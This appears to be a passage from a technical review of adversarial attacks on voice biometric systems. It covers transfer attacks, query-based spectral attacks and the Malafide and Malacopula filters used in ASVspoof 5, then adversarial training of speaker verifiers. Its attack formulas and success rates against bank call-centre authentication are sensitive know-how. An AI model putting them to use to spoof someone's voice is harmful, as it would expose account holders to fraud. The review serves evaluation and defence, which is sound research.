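Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022), in *Adversarial Transformation of Spoofing Attacks for Voice Biometrics*, built the conflict into their loss function. They trained a small network, the adversarial biometrics transformation network, that takes the spectrogram of a spoof and outputs an altered version. The network learns a general way of altering spoofs, so it needs only one pass per recording, whereas PGD solves a new optimisation problem each time.

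The attack network's loss is a detector term plus β times a verifier term. In the white-box version, the verifier term measures how far the spoof's speaker embedding has moved from where it started, so the network learns to leave the voice as it was. The verifier term doesn't push the spoof closer to the customer. The detector term uses a target that favours bona fide speech. If the detector gives a spoof probabilities of 0.9 for spoof and 0.1 for bona fide, the target becomes about 0.09 for spoof and 0.91 for bona fide.

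In the black-box version, the attacker sees only whether the system accepts or rejects a recording. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues trained substitutes for both models on those decisions, then trained the network against the substitutes. They altered only the spoofs in the ASVspoof 2019 test data. The joint EER in the table is computed after assigning the lowest possible score to any recording that either model rejects. The verifier's EER counts spoofs as false identity claims.

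| Attack, black-box | Detector EER, logical access | Verifier EER, logical access | Joint EER, logical access | Joint EER, physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 31.1% | 20.1% | 13.4% |
| PGD, ε = 1 | 7.0% | 31.5% | 25.4% | 26.8% |
| PGD, ε = 5 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Transformation network | 35.2% | 31.5% | 39.2% | 36.6% |

The network raised the detector's EER sharply and left the verifier's almost unchanged, as intended. PGD with the largest budget made the spoofs easier to reject than unaltered ones. The detector recognised nearly all of them, and the verifier's EER also fell, which suggests that the noise had damaged the copied voice. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite in their white-box tests, where ε = 5 did the most harm, but Gomez-Alanis and colleagues saw large budgets backfire in white-box tests too. A larger budget allows every smaller alteration,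 so it cannot weaken the best possible attack, and the failure must come from the way FGSM and PGD used the budget.

These figures are error rates at a threshold that changes with the data, so a joint EER of 39% does not mean that 39% of spoofs would get into an account. The attack alters spectrograms, and Gomez-Alanis and colleagues do not describe converting them back into audio.

Kassis and Hengartner had measured the effect of that last step. With full access to their SENet detector and a large attack budget, they fooled it every time by feeding it altered spectrograms directly. The success rate fell to 59.3% when they rebuilt the sound and the detector computed a new spectrogram from it. When they sent the rebuilt sound to detectors they had not attacked directly, the best success rate was 10.5%, compared with 8.1% for the unaltered spoofs.

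### Kassis and Hengartner's transfer attack

Kassis and Hengartner therefore altered the waveform. In their threat model, a recording must get past a verifier, a detector, speech-to-text software that checks whether the caller said a randomly chosen phrase, and possibly a human listener. The attacker has about 15 minutes of the customer's speech, enough to train a synthesiser. The attacker has no access to the target system's parameters or training data, so the attack relies on transfer from substitute models.

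The experiments compared three losses: the detector loss alone, the verifier loss alone and a weighted sum of the two. Each target system paired one verifier with one of three detectors, all similar to strong entries in the 2019 ASVspoof challenge. The substitute detector always had a different architecture from the target detector, and the two were trained on recordings of different speakers. An attempt counted as a success if both target models accepted the altered spoof, and each success rate is based on 20,000 spoofs. The table gives the best result for each loss over all substitutes and budgets.

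| Target detector | Unaltered spoofs | Detector loss only | Verifier loss only | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lcnnFull | 1.45% | 22.73% | 11.59% | 34.09% |
| lcnnHalf | 3.90% | 52.24% | 36.10% | 73.50% |
| SENet | 3.64% | 66.58% | 93.57% | 91.49% |

The headline figure of 93.57% comes from the verifier loss, not the joint loss. It supports the idea that making a spoof more like the customer can also make it harder to detect, at least for SENet.

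The best result for each of the three methods overstates its success, because an attacker without feedback cannot know which budget will work. Across the six pairings of substitute and target, the joint loss succeeded in an average of 37% of attempts at the smallest budget, ε = 0.001, compared with 26% for the detector loss and 22% for the verifier loss. At ε = 0.005, the joint and verifier losses averaged 45% and 44%. Kassis and Hengartner conclude that the joint loss is much better on average, but their results clearly support this only for small budgets.

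The effect of a larger budget also depended on the target. With the verifier loss, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.007 increased success against the system with SENet from 30.5% to over 90%, but reduced success against the system with lcnnFull from 11.6% to 1.05%. The attack and the target verifier were the same in both cases. The verifier must have accepted over 90% of the recordings at ε = 0.007 for the attack to succeed that often against the SENet system, so lcnnFull was responsible for nearly all the rejections in the other system. A low joint rate therefore does not always mean that the verifier no longer recognizes the customer's voice.

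The other two checks were small. Google's speech recogniser transcribed 18 of 25 altered spoofs the same as the originals, and five of the other seven were unintelligible even before they were altered. In a listening test like Kreuk and colleagues', 20 people compared altered and unaltered spoofs. They were right 54% of the time on average, which was not significantly better than guessing. This suggests that the alteration was hard to hear, but it doesn't show that the spoof would convince someone who knew the customer.

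### Over the telephone

For the telephone test, Kassis and Hengartner compressed the altered audio with Opus, a codec that WhatsApp uses, sent it over the internet between two servers and simulated the loss of 2% of the packets. They crafted the alteration on a copy that had already been through the codec. At the largest budget, between 10% and 37.2% of attempts succeeded, depending on the models. Unaltered spoofs succeeded 1.8% and 5.8% of the time, respectively, in those two cases.

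Compression often made small alterations ineffective. At ε = 0.001, one combination accepted 3.0% of the altered spoofs, compared with 5.3% of the unaltered ones. However, the drop from 93.57% to 37.2% does not measure the codec's effect, because the researchers also swapped the substitute and target models and added a second verifier.

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner placed real telephone calls to a test account on Amazon's call-centre service and fed the recordings to eight detectors. The detectors accepted between 6% and 57% of the altered spoofs. The lowest rate was for a detector built on wav2vec 2.0, a large pre-trained speech model. That detector had accepted 1.5% of the unaltered spoofs. The tests did not include a verifier, so they don't show how often the attack would fool both models on a real call.

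### Up to 99% after six attempts

The 2023 study also casts doubt on how far the 2021 results generalise. Kassis and Hengartner crafted audio against a substitute detector, an LCNN, and tested it on 13 others trained on ASVspoof 2019. A target with the same architecture as the substitute accepted up to 55.9% of the altered spoofs, compared with 3.2% of the unaltered ones. RawDarts, a detector that works on the raw waveform, accepted 1.9% of both. Kassis and Hengartner conclude that attacks transfer mainly to detectors that ordinary noise can also confuse. That may be too general, since the later attack by Hai and colleagues transferred well to AASIST. However, training the substitute for that attack required the target's outputs for many recordings.

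The 2023 attack changes features that many detectors use to recognise synthetic speech, such as unnaturally clean silences, instead of relying on transfer between detectors. A final step applies the verifier loss from 2021. The attacker gets no scores from the target and only three or six attempts, a limit that banks might set.

The published results for combined systems include repeated attempts and a speech-to-text check. If S is the success rate after three attempts, the share of single attempts that pass both the verifier and the detector is [1 − (1 − S)^(1/3)] / 0.86, where 0.86 is the assumed pass rate for the text check. This share can be compared with the product of the two models' separate pass rates.

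| Verifier and detector | Verifier accepts | Detector accepts | Both, if independent | Both, from published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector and MCG | 94.3% | 65.8% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| i-vector and RawDarts | 94.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| Amazon Voice ID and SSNet | 65.3% | 61.8% | 40.4% | 47.0% |
| Amazon Voice ID and RawDarts | 65.3% | 15.8% | 10.3% | 3.2% |
| Amazon Voice ID and LCNN | 65.3% | 17.9% | 11.7% | 1.9% |

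The i-vector verifier, an older statistical design, accepts almost everything, so its acceptance rate can depend only slightly on whether a recording fools the detector. With Amazon's commercial verifier, Voice ID, the product is too low for one detector and several times too high for two others. Only about a fifth of the recordings that fooled RawDarts also passed Voice ID. The rest may have failed because the alterations damaged the voice, or because the recordings were poor copies from the start. The second explanation seems more likely, because Voice ID accepted nearly as many spoofs after the alterations (65.3%) as before (69.2%).

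Human listeners did notice a change in the voice. They judged a genuine recording and a spoof to come from different people in 50% of pairs when the spoof had been altered, and in 30% when it had not. The test used only six speakers, and the researchers had told participants its purpose.

The study's success rate of up to 99% is for six attempts, and it is calculated from a single-attempt rate of about 54% by assuming that the attempts are independent. If a synthesiser copies one customer's voice badly, all six attempts on that account may fail, so the true figure could be much lower. Kassis and Hengartner also chose their 474 spoofs by ear for quality. This is reasonable for modelling an attacker with a good synthesiser, but it makes the rates hard to compare with those for randomly chosen spoofs. Voice ID had no spoofing detector during the tests, and Amazon added one after the researchers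 reported their findings.

### SMIA: searching with the target's feedback

*Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that repeatedly queries the combined system. SMIA changes only the quiet parts of a spoof's spectrogram, either silencing them or filling them in from louder moments at the same frequency. It then rebuilds the sound, submits it and uses the system's score or decision to choose the next settings. Each recording can take up to 300 queries, with up to 100 in each of three modes. The attempt counts as a success if the combined system accepts any version.

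The ASVspoof 2019 test used 150 spoofs from 30 speakers. For LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech, Kamel and colleagues used a modern synthesiser to generate five spoofs for each of 40 speakers.

| Verifier and test data | RawNet2 | RawGAT-ST | RawPC-Darts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector, ASVspoof 2019 | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| DeepSpeaker, ASVspoof 2019 | 59% | 71% | 30% |
| x-vector, LibriSpeech | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
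| DeepSpeaker, LibriSpeech | 93.5% | 93.5% | 66.5% |

Kamel and colleagues attribute the 66.5% joint success rate to a conflict between the two aims. They say the changes needed to fool RawPC-Darts are strong enough to damage the speaker's vocal identity, so DeepSpeaker rejects the recording. When they attacked the models separately on LibriSpeech, they fooled DeepSpeaker in 97.5% of attempts and RawPC-Darts in 87.9%. If the two outcomes were independent, the joint rate would be about 86%, so the lower observed rate fits their explanation. The drop in the joint rate to 30% on ASVspoof 2019 fits it even better, since the attack fooled RawPC-Darts alone in 87% of attempts on that data.

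The evidence is indirect, though, because the separate and joint attacks produced different recordings. With the x-vector verifier, the joint rate of 92.5% is higher than the 87.9% for RawPC-Darts alone, which would be impossible if both rates came from the same recordings. A direct test would record which model rejected each failed attempt.

Kamel and colleagues compare SMIA unfairly with the 2023 attack. For the x-vector verifier, they report that the 2023 attack had success rates of 14.25% with RawGAT-ST and 9.67% with RawPC-Darts, compared with 93% and 82% for SMIA. In Kassis and Hengartner's published results, those two lower numbers are the success rates of *unaltered* spoofs after six attempts, and the first is for a different verifier. Their attack reached 48% and 58% with the x-vector verifier. SMIA may still be stronger, but it had up to 300 queries with feedback, while the earlier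 attack had six attempts and no feedback. As with FakeBob, a limit on failed attempts would stop most of SMIA's search.

All four studies attacked systems that require both models to accept. Kurnaz and colleagues note that combined systems no longer have to work this way. If a system adds the two scores, the attacker has to reach only one threshold. Under the non-linear rule they discuss, the lower score dominates, so the attacker faces nearly the same problem as with a cascade.

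## The adversarial filters in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation

ASVspoof 5 was the first shared public test to include altered spoofs. Seven of the sixteen attacks in its evaluation data are spoofs that the organisers passed through an adversarial filter, a set of numbers that alters every recording by the same rule. For earlier editions, as Wang and colleagues explain in their 2024 overview, the organisers had checked only that the spoofs fooled a verifier. For the fifth, the researchers who supplied the spoofs could also test them against stand-in models (one verifier and three detectors) and tune their synthesisers accordingly. The organisers went further with the filters, which they computed from a model's gradients.

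### Why filters suit a shared dataset

PGD has to search for a new perturbation for every recording. The detector track alone has 542,086 spoofed recordings from the sixteen attacks, so creating seven attacks this way would have taken a very large number of searches. In their paper on the database, Wang and colleagues name the computation required as the drawback of crafting noise for single recordings.

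Such noise is also fragile. It has one value for each audio sample, or 64,000 values for four seconds of speech, and stops working if it no longer lines up with the recording. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Malafide* that even slight distortion can make it ineffective. That would be a serious problem in ASVspoof 5, whose organisers compressed many of the recordings after the attack with MP3, telephone codecs or a neural codec.

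A filter with 1,025 coefficients works on recordings of any length, and shifting the recording in time does not matter. The attacker computes it once and can then apply it during a live call. (Some papers on these filters call their optimisation "adversarial training", but it trains the attack and leaves the defending model as it was.)

### Malafide: hiding the traces of synthesis

Malafide takes a spoof that already sounds like the customer and tries to make the detector accept it. The filter replaces each audio sample with a weighted sum of that sample and its neighbours:

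y[n] = Σⱼ m[j] · x[n − j], with j running from −(L − 1)/2 to (L − 1)/2

Here x is the spoof, m holds the filter's coefficients and L is the filter length, meaning the number of coefficients. At 16,000 samples per second, 257 coefficients span 16 milliseconds and 1,025 span 64. Suppose a filter has only three coefficients: 1 for the current sample, 0.2 for the one before and −0.3 for the one after. If three successive samples are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, the middle one becomes 0.30 + 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.26. Such a filter makes some frequencies louder and others quieter.

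The attacker chooses the coefficients that solve

maximise Σᵢ D(xᵢ ∗ m)

where D is the detector's score for bona fide speech, ∗ stands for the filtering, and the sum runs over many spoofs from one synthesiser. Each synthesiser gets its own filter because each leaves its own traces. One filter that Panariello and colleagues crafted against RawNet2 weakened the sound mainly around 450 Hz, 900 Hz, 1.3 kHz, 4 kHz and 8 kHz, which suggests that RawNet2 had relied on traces at those frequencies.

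The attack resets the central coefficient to 1 after every update, so the original speech always remains in the output. Only the filter length limits the rest, because there is no perturbation budget ε. These limits are loose. The other coefficients start as random numbers between −√(3/L) and √(3/L), which gives them about as much combined energy as the central one. Before any optimisation, the filter therefore adds roughly as much altered sound as there is speech, whereas the waveform budgets in the earlier examples kept the alteration about 16 to 36 dB below the speech. Optimisation can shrink the coefficients but doesn't have to. In informal listening tests, short filters preserved the speech better and long ones added audible reverberation. The longest damaged the voice so much that the spoofs stopped fooling the verifier.

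Panariello and colleagues tested the attack on the thirteen kinds of spoof in the 2019 logical access test data. They computed the filters on half of the recordings and measured the results on the other half, which came from the same synthesisers. The third detector in the table uses wav2vec 2.0, which was pre-trained on unlabelled speech through self-supervised learning. Each figure is the highest EER over seven filter lengths from 65 to 4,097.

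| Detector tested | No filter | Filters crafted against AASIST | Against RawNet2 | Against the self-supervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.7% | 13.9% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 23.9% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Self-supervised | 1.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 12.3% |

Filters crafted against AASIST worked better on RawNet2 than on AASIST. AASIST reuses part of RawNet2's architecture, which could explain the transfer, but filters crafted against RawNet2 barely affected AASIST. Filters crafted against the self-supervised detector made spoofs easier for AASIST to reject.

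Longer filters were not reliably stronger, although Panariello and colleagues expected them to be. Against AASIST, the white-box EER was 13.9% with 513 coefficients and 6.6% with 4,097. A long filter can reproduce any shorter one by setting its outer coefficients to zero, so the best long filter must be at least as strong as the best short one. The search must have failed to find it, much as PGD failed to benefit from its largest budgets in the tests by Gomez-Alanis and colleagues.

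The researchers fused each detector's scores with a speaker verifier's to test whether the filtered spoofs also got past the verifier. They measured the SASV-EER, an equal error rate that counts both spoofs and genuine speech from non-target speakers as trials to reject. They used a filter length of 257 coefficients, which gave the highest average SASV-EER.

| Detector in the combined system | No filter | Filter crafted against AASIST | Against RawNet2 | Against the self-supervised detector |
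|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2% | 11.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| RawNet2 | 2.6% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Self-supervised | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The white-box attack raised the SASV-EER about ninefold with AASIST but hardly at all with the self-supervised detector, even though a filter of the same length had raised that detector's own EER from 1.0% to 6.8%. Panariello and colleagues think fooling this more complex detector takes so much distortion that the verifier no longer recognises the voice. This is plausible, but they did not score the verifier separately, and some of the difference comes from the ordinary speakers in the pool, whom the filter does not affect.

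### Malacopula: moving the voice closer to the customer's

A linear filter can only strengthen, weaken or delay frequencies that are already in the recording. Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, wanted to change the voice itself, so they used a non-linear design called a generalised Hammerstein model. It has K parallel branches. Branch k raises every sample to the power k and then applies its own linear filter, and the model adds up the results:

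y = Σₖ xᵏ ∗ (w ⊙ cₖ), with k running from 1 to K

The vector cₖ holds the L coefficients of branch k, w is a triangular window that fades them out towards both ends, and ⊙ multiplies the two value by value. The last step divides the output by its peak, so the loudest sample has magnitude 1. Raising a signal to a power can create new frequencies. For example, squaring a pure 200 Hz tone gives a 400 Hz tone plus a constant, and cubing it gives tones at 200 and 600 Hz. With K = 1, only a linear filter remains. The largest version in the experiments, with K = 5 and L = 1,025, has 5,125 coefficients.

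The objective is the cosine score from the verifier:

minimise 1 − cos(f(y), f(e))

where f computes the speaker embedding and e is an enrolment recording of the customer. Because the customer's voice is part of the objective, the attacker needs a separate filter for each pairing of customer and synthesiser. Malafide needs only one per synthesiser.

Todisco and colleagues computed gradients with CAM++, used ECAPA-TDNN to choose the best version of each filter, and kept ERes2Net for testing. On the 2019 logical access data, every combination of L and K raised the EER for spoofs on all three verifiers. The EER rose most on CAM++, as expected, but the rise on ERes2Net shows that the effect transfers to a verifier that was not used in the optimisation. The filters made some spoofs much more effective but did little for others that were already effective. Todisco and colleagues do not describe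 splitting the recordings into two halves, as the Malafide experiments did, so the evidence for transfer to new recordings is weaker.

The attack also lowered the predicted quality of the speech. An automatic predictor of listeners' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, most often gave the unfiltered spoofs about 3 or 4 and the filtered ones between 1 and 2. Smaller filters reduced it less. Filtering also made the spoofs easier for AASIST to recognise. Its EER fell for eleven of the thirteen kinds and rose very slightly for the other two, where it stayed low. In a cascade, a Malacopula filter could therefore help a spoof get past the verifier but cause the detector to reject it.

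Todisco and colleagues did not conclude that detectors would always catch it. The 2019 recordings are clean studio speech, and the distortion resembles background or channel noise, so it might be hidden in ordinary recordings. ASVspoof 5 provides a test of this because its speakers recorded themselves at home or in the office.

### Eight synthesisers in training, sixteen new attacks in the test

The challenge's training set has 163,560 spoofs from eight text-to-speech systems, with no converted voices or filtered speech. The development set, which teams use to choose between versions of a model, adds five text-to-speech and three voice conversion systems, again without filters. The challenge's closed condition permits only the official training data for a stand-alone detector, while the open condition also allows outside data and pre-trained models. *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based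 Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) describes a detector built under the closed condition.

Nine of the sixteen evaluation attacks are plain synthetic or converted speech. The other seven (A18, A20, A23, A27, A30, A31 and A32) add adversarial filters. The organisers crafted the Malafide filters against AASIST, one of their two baseline detectors, so the Malafide results are white-box for AASIST and measure transfer to RawNet2, the other baseline detector. They crafted the Malacopula filters against CAM++, but their baseline verifier is an ECAPA-TDNN, so the Malacopula results measure transfer to that verifier.

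The table gives EERs before and after filtering from the database paper. The verifier's EER counts only spoofs as false claims.

| Attack | Spoof and filter | Verifier | RawNet2 | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A18 | A17 + Malafide | 44.6% → 34.3% | 22.6% → 57.6% | 16.4% → 50.0% |
| A20 | A12 + Malafide | 37.1% → 35.8% | 78.9% → 47.0% | 78.9% → 33.7% |
| A23 | A09 + Malafide | 17.0% → 27.1% | 16.8% → 30.4% | 7.1% → 32.8% |
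| A27 | A26 + Malacopula | 15.8% → 34.7% | 42.0% → 38.9% | 31.4% → 27.6% |
| A31 | A22 + Malacopula | 27.5% → 37.1% | 24.5% → 33.2% | 17.6% → 27.5% |
| A32 | A25 + Malacopula | 10.0% → 29.3% | 29.8% → 29.8% | 21.0% → 19.5% |
| A30 | A17 + both | 44.6% → 41.1% | 22.6% → 42.3% | 16.4% → 42.9% |

A18 is the clearest success for Malafide. Both detectors went from separating most of the spoofs to performing at chance, and compression didn't undo the effect. AASIST's EER was 52% without compression and 49% with it. However, the filter also made the spoofs less effective against the verifier, whose EER fell by ten points. All three single Malacopula filters raised the verifier's EER, by between 10 and 19 points. Two of them made the spoofs no harder, or slightly easier, for either detector to catch, while the third (A31) made them harder for both. Ordinary recording conditions therefore did not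 generally hide the distortion, but A31 is an exception to the 2024 finding.

The rows for A20 and A23 are less reliable because the unfiltered versions of these spoofs, A12 and A09, are in the development set, which has different speakers and no compression. Wang and colleagues treat A23 as the one case in which Malafide also made a spoof more dangerous to the verifier, whose EER rose from 17.0% to 27.1%. However, the EER on A23 without compression was 13.3%, lower than on the unfiltered spoof, so compression is the more likely cause of the rise. Compression can't explain the results on A20. The filter was supposed to raise AASIST's scores for these spoofs, but it made the attack weaker. AASIST detected the filtered spoofs much better than the unfiltered ones, even when the recordings were uncompressed (30.7%).

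A30 shows that fooling the verifier can conflict with fooling the spoofing detector. The organisers took the A18 recordings, already filtered to fool AASIST, and applied a small Malacopula filter. The verifier's EER rose from 34.3% to 41.1%, but AASIST's fell from 50.0% to 42.9%, so the second filter partly undid the first. A joint loss, like the one Kassis and Hengartner used, might balance the two aims better than two filters in a row, but ASVspoof 5 includes no such attack.

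Malafide's effect on combined systems depended on their design. The min a-DCF, a weighted measure of errors, rose from 0.56 on A17 to 0.72 on A18 for the organisers' integrated baseline, but fell from 0.88 to 0.74 for their fusion baseline. The latter probably fell because the filter had damaged the copied voice, not because the fusion baseline resisted Malafide. That baseline did hardly better overall than the verifier alone, and the 2024 overview concludes that its detector contributed no useful information.

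The hardest attack for the baselines was A19, which had no adversarial filter. It was made with MaryTTS, an old type of synthesiser that joins snippets of the customer's real speech. The verifier's EER on A19 was about 50% and AASIST's was 60%.

### A quality predictor beats the baseline detectors

The organisers also ran an automatic quality predictor on the data and used its ratings as detection scores. This worked well on the filtered attacks. The predictor's EER was 1.1% on A27, compared with 27.6% for AASIST, and 0.8% on A32. On A18, the hardest of the seven for AASIST, it was 9.2%. Over all sixteen attacks, the predictor's EER was 26.6%, lower than AASIST's 29.1% and RawNet2's 36.0%, although it had not been trained to detect spoofs.

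These adversarial examples are therefore quite unlike the barely audible ones in the listening tests by Kreuk and colleagues. The organisers did not run formal listening tests this time, but after casual listening they describe the filtered speech as comparatively poor, and they suggest adding quality estimates to detectors. The predictor would be a bad defence by itself, since its EER on A28, a good modern synthesiser, was 56%. An attacker who knew about the predictor could also add a term for sound quality to either filter's objective, since neither has one.

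### How the challenge entries did

The organisers' later results paper, published by Wang and colleagues in January 2026, analyses the entries of 53 teams. It scores detectors by minDCF, a weighted sum of the rates at which they reject genuine speech and accept spoofs. A detector that accepts everything scores 1. The per-attack results cover the better half of the entries.

In the closed condition, Malafide made the detection cost substantially higher for A18 than for A17. Malacopula, used in A27 and A30, raised it by less, and the winning detector had a lower cost on these two attacks than on the unfiltered spoofs. For combined systems, A27 and A30 raised the median min a-DCF by more than 0.1, which makes sense because Malacopula targets the verifier. MaryTTS was again the hardest attack in both tracks.

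In the open condition, where the best entries used large pre-trained speech models, detection costs fell for all kinds of attack and the gap between them narrowed considerably. Filtered spoofs were still somewhat harder overall, although the hardest single attack, A28, has no filter. Among the filtered attacks, A18 was the easiest for combined systems and A30 the hardest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to A18's easily detected synthesiser and A30's extra Malacopula filter.

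The leading teams prepared for unseen attacks with added noise, codecs, reverberation, changes of speed and pitch, and masking of parts of the spectrum, according to the results paper. The paper doesn't list adversarial training for any of them, though the ban on outside data would not have prevented a team from crafting adversarial examples from the training set. The challenge results therefore provide evidence about pre-training and varied data, but very little about adversarial training.

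One of the listed methods, RawBoost, is similar to the attack. Several leading teams used it to distort training audio at random with a generalised Hammerstein model, the same kind of model as Malacopula. Their detectors were therefore trained on random filters of this kind, but never on one computed to fool a model. It is unclear whether this helped. The closed-condition winner, which did well on A27 and A30, lists low-pass filtering among its methods but not RawBoost.

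Some systems that use pre-trained models still have difficulty with the filters. In 2026, Tan and colleagues found A18, A20, A23, A27, A30 and A31 hard to separate with their integrated three-class model. These are six of the seven filtered attacks. The seventh, A32, was also the filtered attack on which both of the organisers' baseline detectors had their lowest EER.

### An attacker who optimises against the entry itself

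Teams submitted scores rather than models, so the organisers could not have computed gradients through the entries, and every team faced the same filters. A good result on the filtered attacks therefore means that filters crafted against AASIST and CAM++ did not transfer to that system. This is useful to know because many real attackers would have only public models and no feedback from the target. A bad result is more conclusive, since it shows that an attack made without any access to the system already works.

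The Malafide experiments indicate that a detector can do well against filters crafted for another detector and still be vulnerable to an attacker who has access to it. With filters crafted against AASIST, using 1,025 coefficients as in ASVspoof 5, the self-supervised detector had an EER of 0.15%, lower than its 1.0% without a filter, while RawNet2 had an EER of 15.8%. When Panariello and colleagues crafted filters of the same length against the self-supervised detector itself, its EER was 12.3%, almost the same as AASIST's 12.7% under its own white-box attack. The leading open-condition entries in ASVspoof 5 rely on self-supervised models of this type.

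By contrast, the self-supervised detector's SASV-EER of 1.6% suggests that a verifier would stop most of these spoofs. But that test used a filter with 257 coefficients, which was only about half as effective against this detector as one with 1,025, and the filter's objective did not include the verifier. An attacker facing a combined system would include both models in the objective. Instead of using a fixed filter, the attacker could also optimise each recording separately, which allows every change that the filter can make and many more.

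Teams could run the white-box test on their own systems with little effort, because the code for both filters is public and computing a Malafide filter takes fifteen passes over a set of spoofs.

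## Adversarial training of the speaker verifier

A team could add the altered recordings that fooled its model to the training data and retrain, but an attacker could then compute new alterations for the retrained model. In adversarial training, the team therefore computes new alterations against the current model for every batch of training data.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the recordings as they are. Adversarial training uses the worst permitted version of each recording:

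minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The label y is the true speaker. The maximum is the attack problem that FGSM and PGD solve approximately, and the minimisation is ordinary training. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so the model learns to resist the alterations that the attack used in training finds.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write out the procedure for PGD. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, applied it to speech with ten steps of 0.0004 and a budget of 0.002. With those settings, one batch goes as follows:

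1. Take a batch of recordings with their speaker labels, and start each δ at zero or at a random point within the budget.
2. Run the altered recordings through the network and compute the slope of the loss for every audio sample, keeping the parameters fixed.
3. Move every sample by 0.0004 in the direction that raises the loss, and clip any total change beyond ±0.002.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
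5. Keep δ fixed, compute the slope of the loss for every parameter, and update the parameters so that the network favours the correct speaker.
6. Discard the altered recordings and move on to the next batch.

Ten steps of 0.0004 add up to 0.004, the full width of the permitted range, so a sample that starts at one edge can reach the other.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. With ten steps, each parameter update takes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, so training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. This limited Jati and colleagues to ten steps, even with a network of only 219,000 parameters. The finished model runs as fast as one trained without attacks.

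Most speech studies also keep the unaltered recordings in the loss. Jati and colleagues use

(1 − w) · L(θ, x, y) + w · L(θ, x + δ, y)

with w = 0.5. Equal weights do not mean equal influence. If the network gives the right speaker a probability of 0.9 on the clean recording and 0.1 on the altered one, the two cross-entropy losses are about 0.11 and 2.30, so the altered recording supplies 96% of the total.

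### Gradient reversal is a different method

Much of the speaker verification literature uses "adversarial training" to mean something other than training on adversarial examples. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) list the term among their keywords in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Robust Speaker Verification*, but their aim is to make embeddings insensitive to background noise. They add noise, music or other people's speech to the training recordings and train a second network to predict from the embedding which kind they added. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks flips the sign of the gradients passed back to the embedding network. Each update therefore trains the second network to make better predictions and the embedding network to make those predictions worse, which gradually removes traces of the noise from the embedding.

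This method trains the speaker verifier against a classifier that is used only during training, not against recordings optimised to fool the verifier. Its EER on a hard VoxCeleb1 test with mixed noise was 2.74%, compared with 2.79% for ordinary noise augmentation, but this result is not evidence about robustness to PGD attacks. *Adversarial Speaker Verification* (2019) also uses gradient reversal, to suppress the effects of recording conditions, though its title suggests adversarial attacks.

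### Known speakers in training, strangers in use

The studies with the most detailed results trained and tested speaker classifiers. A classifier has one output for each of a fixed set of speakers, and it is right if the true speaker's output is the highest. A verifier has to work for customers who were not in the training data, so engineers discard the classification layer and compare the embedding with the enrolled one. Jati and colleagues justify using classifiers instead of verifiers by pointing out that most modern verifiers learn their embeddings by classifying training speakers.

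Robustness in classifying speakers may not carry over to verifying them. Suppose an attack lowers the cosine similarity between a recording and its own speaker from 0.70 to 0.45, while the closest other speaker is at 0.40. A classifier that picks the closest speaker is still correct, but a verifier with a threshold of 0.50 rejects the genuine speaker. The loss also covers only speakers in the training set, so the network may be robust on their voices and much less robust on others.

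These classifier studies also differ in using untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier picks any wrong speaker. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) chose them in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* because they succeed more easily and should be harder to defend against. In verification, the nearest equivalent is an attack that makes the bank reject a genuine customer, but an impostor has to produce an embedding close to one particular person's.

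### Verification on TIMIT, 2019

*Adversarial regularization for end-to-end robust speaker verification* (2019), an early study, describes experiments that measured verification on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. It used two methods to alter the training data, FGSM and local distributional smoothness. The second method searches for the small change that most alters the network's output, and it needs no labels because the search doesn't depend on the correct answer.

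Training with FGSM reduced the EER on altered recordings by 30.11%, and the label-free method reduced it by 22.12%, both in relative terms. Lan and colleagues report that the attack had raised the EER from 4.87% to 11.89% and that FGSM training lowered it to 8.31%. This reversed about half of the increase, but they consider the improvement too small.

The EER on ordinary speech also fell, by 18.89% with FGSM and 5.54% with the label-free method. Later studies usually found that adversarial training made performance on ordinary speech worse. The difference may come from dataset size, since a model that overfits a small dataset can benefit from almost any extra variation. Joshi and colleagues write that the purpose of this work was to avoid overfitting and that its tests of robustness were limited.

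Under Lan and colleagues' classification, the attacks changed features instead of waveforms and did not take the defence into account. An attacker who recomputed the alterations for the defended model might have raised the EER back above 8.31%.

### Waveform attacks on 251 speakers, 2020

Jati and colleagues worked with waveforms and used stronger attacks. They used 100 hours of LibriSpeech from 251 speakers, training on 90% of each speaker's recordings and testing on the other 10%. Their network computed mel-band energies and passed them through eight convolutional layers. With ε = 0.002, the speech was about 30 dB louder than the alteration. The table gives the share of test recordings that each model assigned to the right speaker, averaged over ten runs.

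| Test condition | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Lipschitz regularisation | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| FGSM | 25% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 2% | 9% | 10% | 58% |
| PGD-100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

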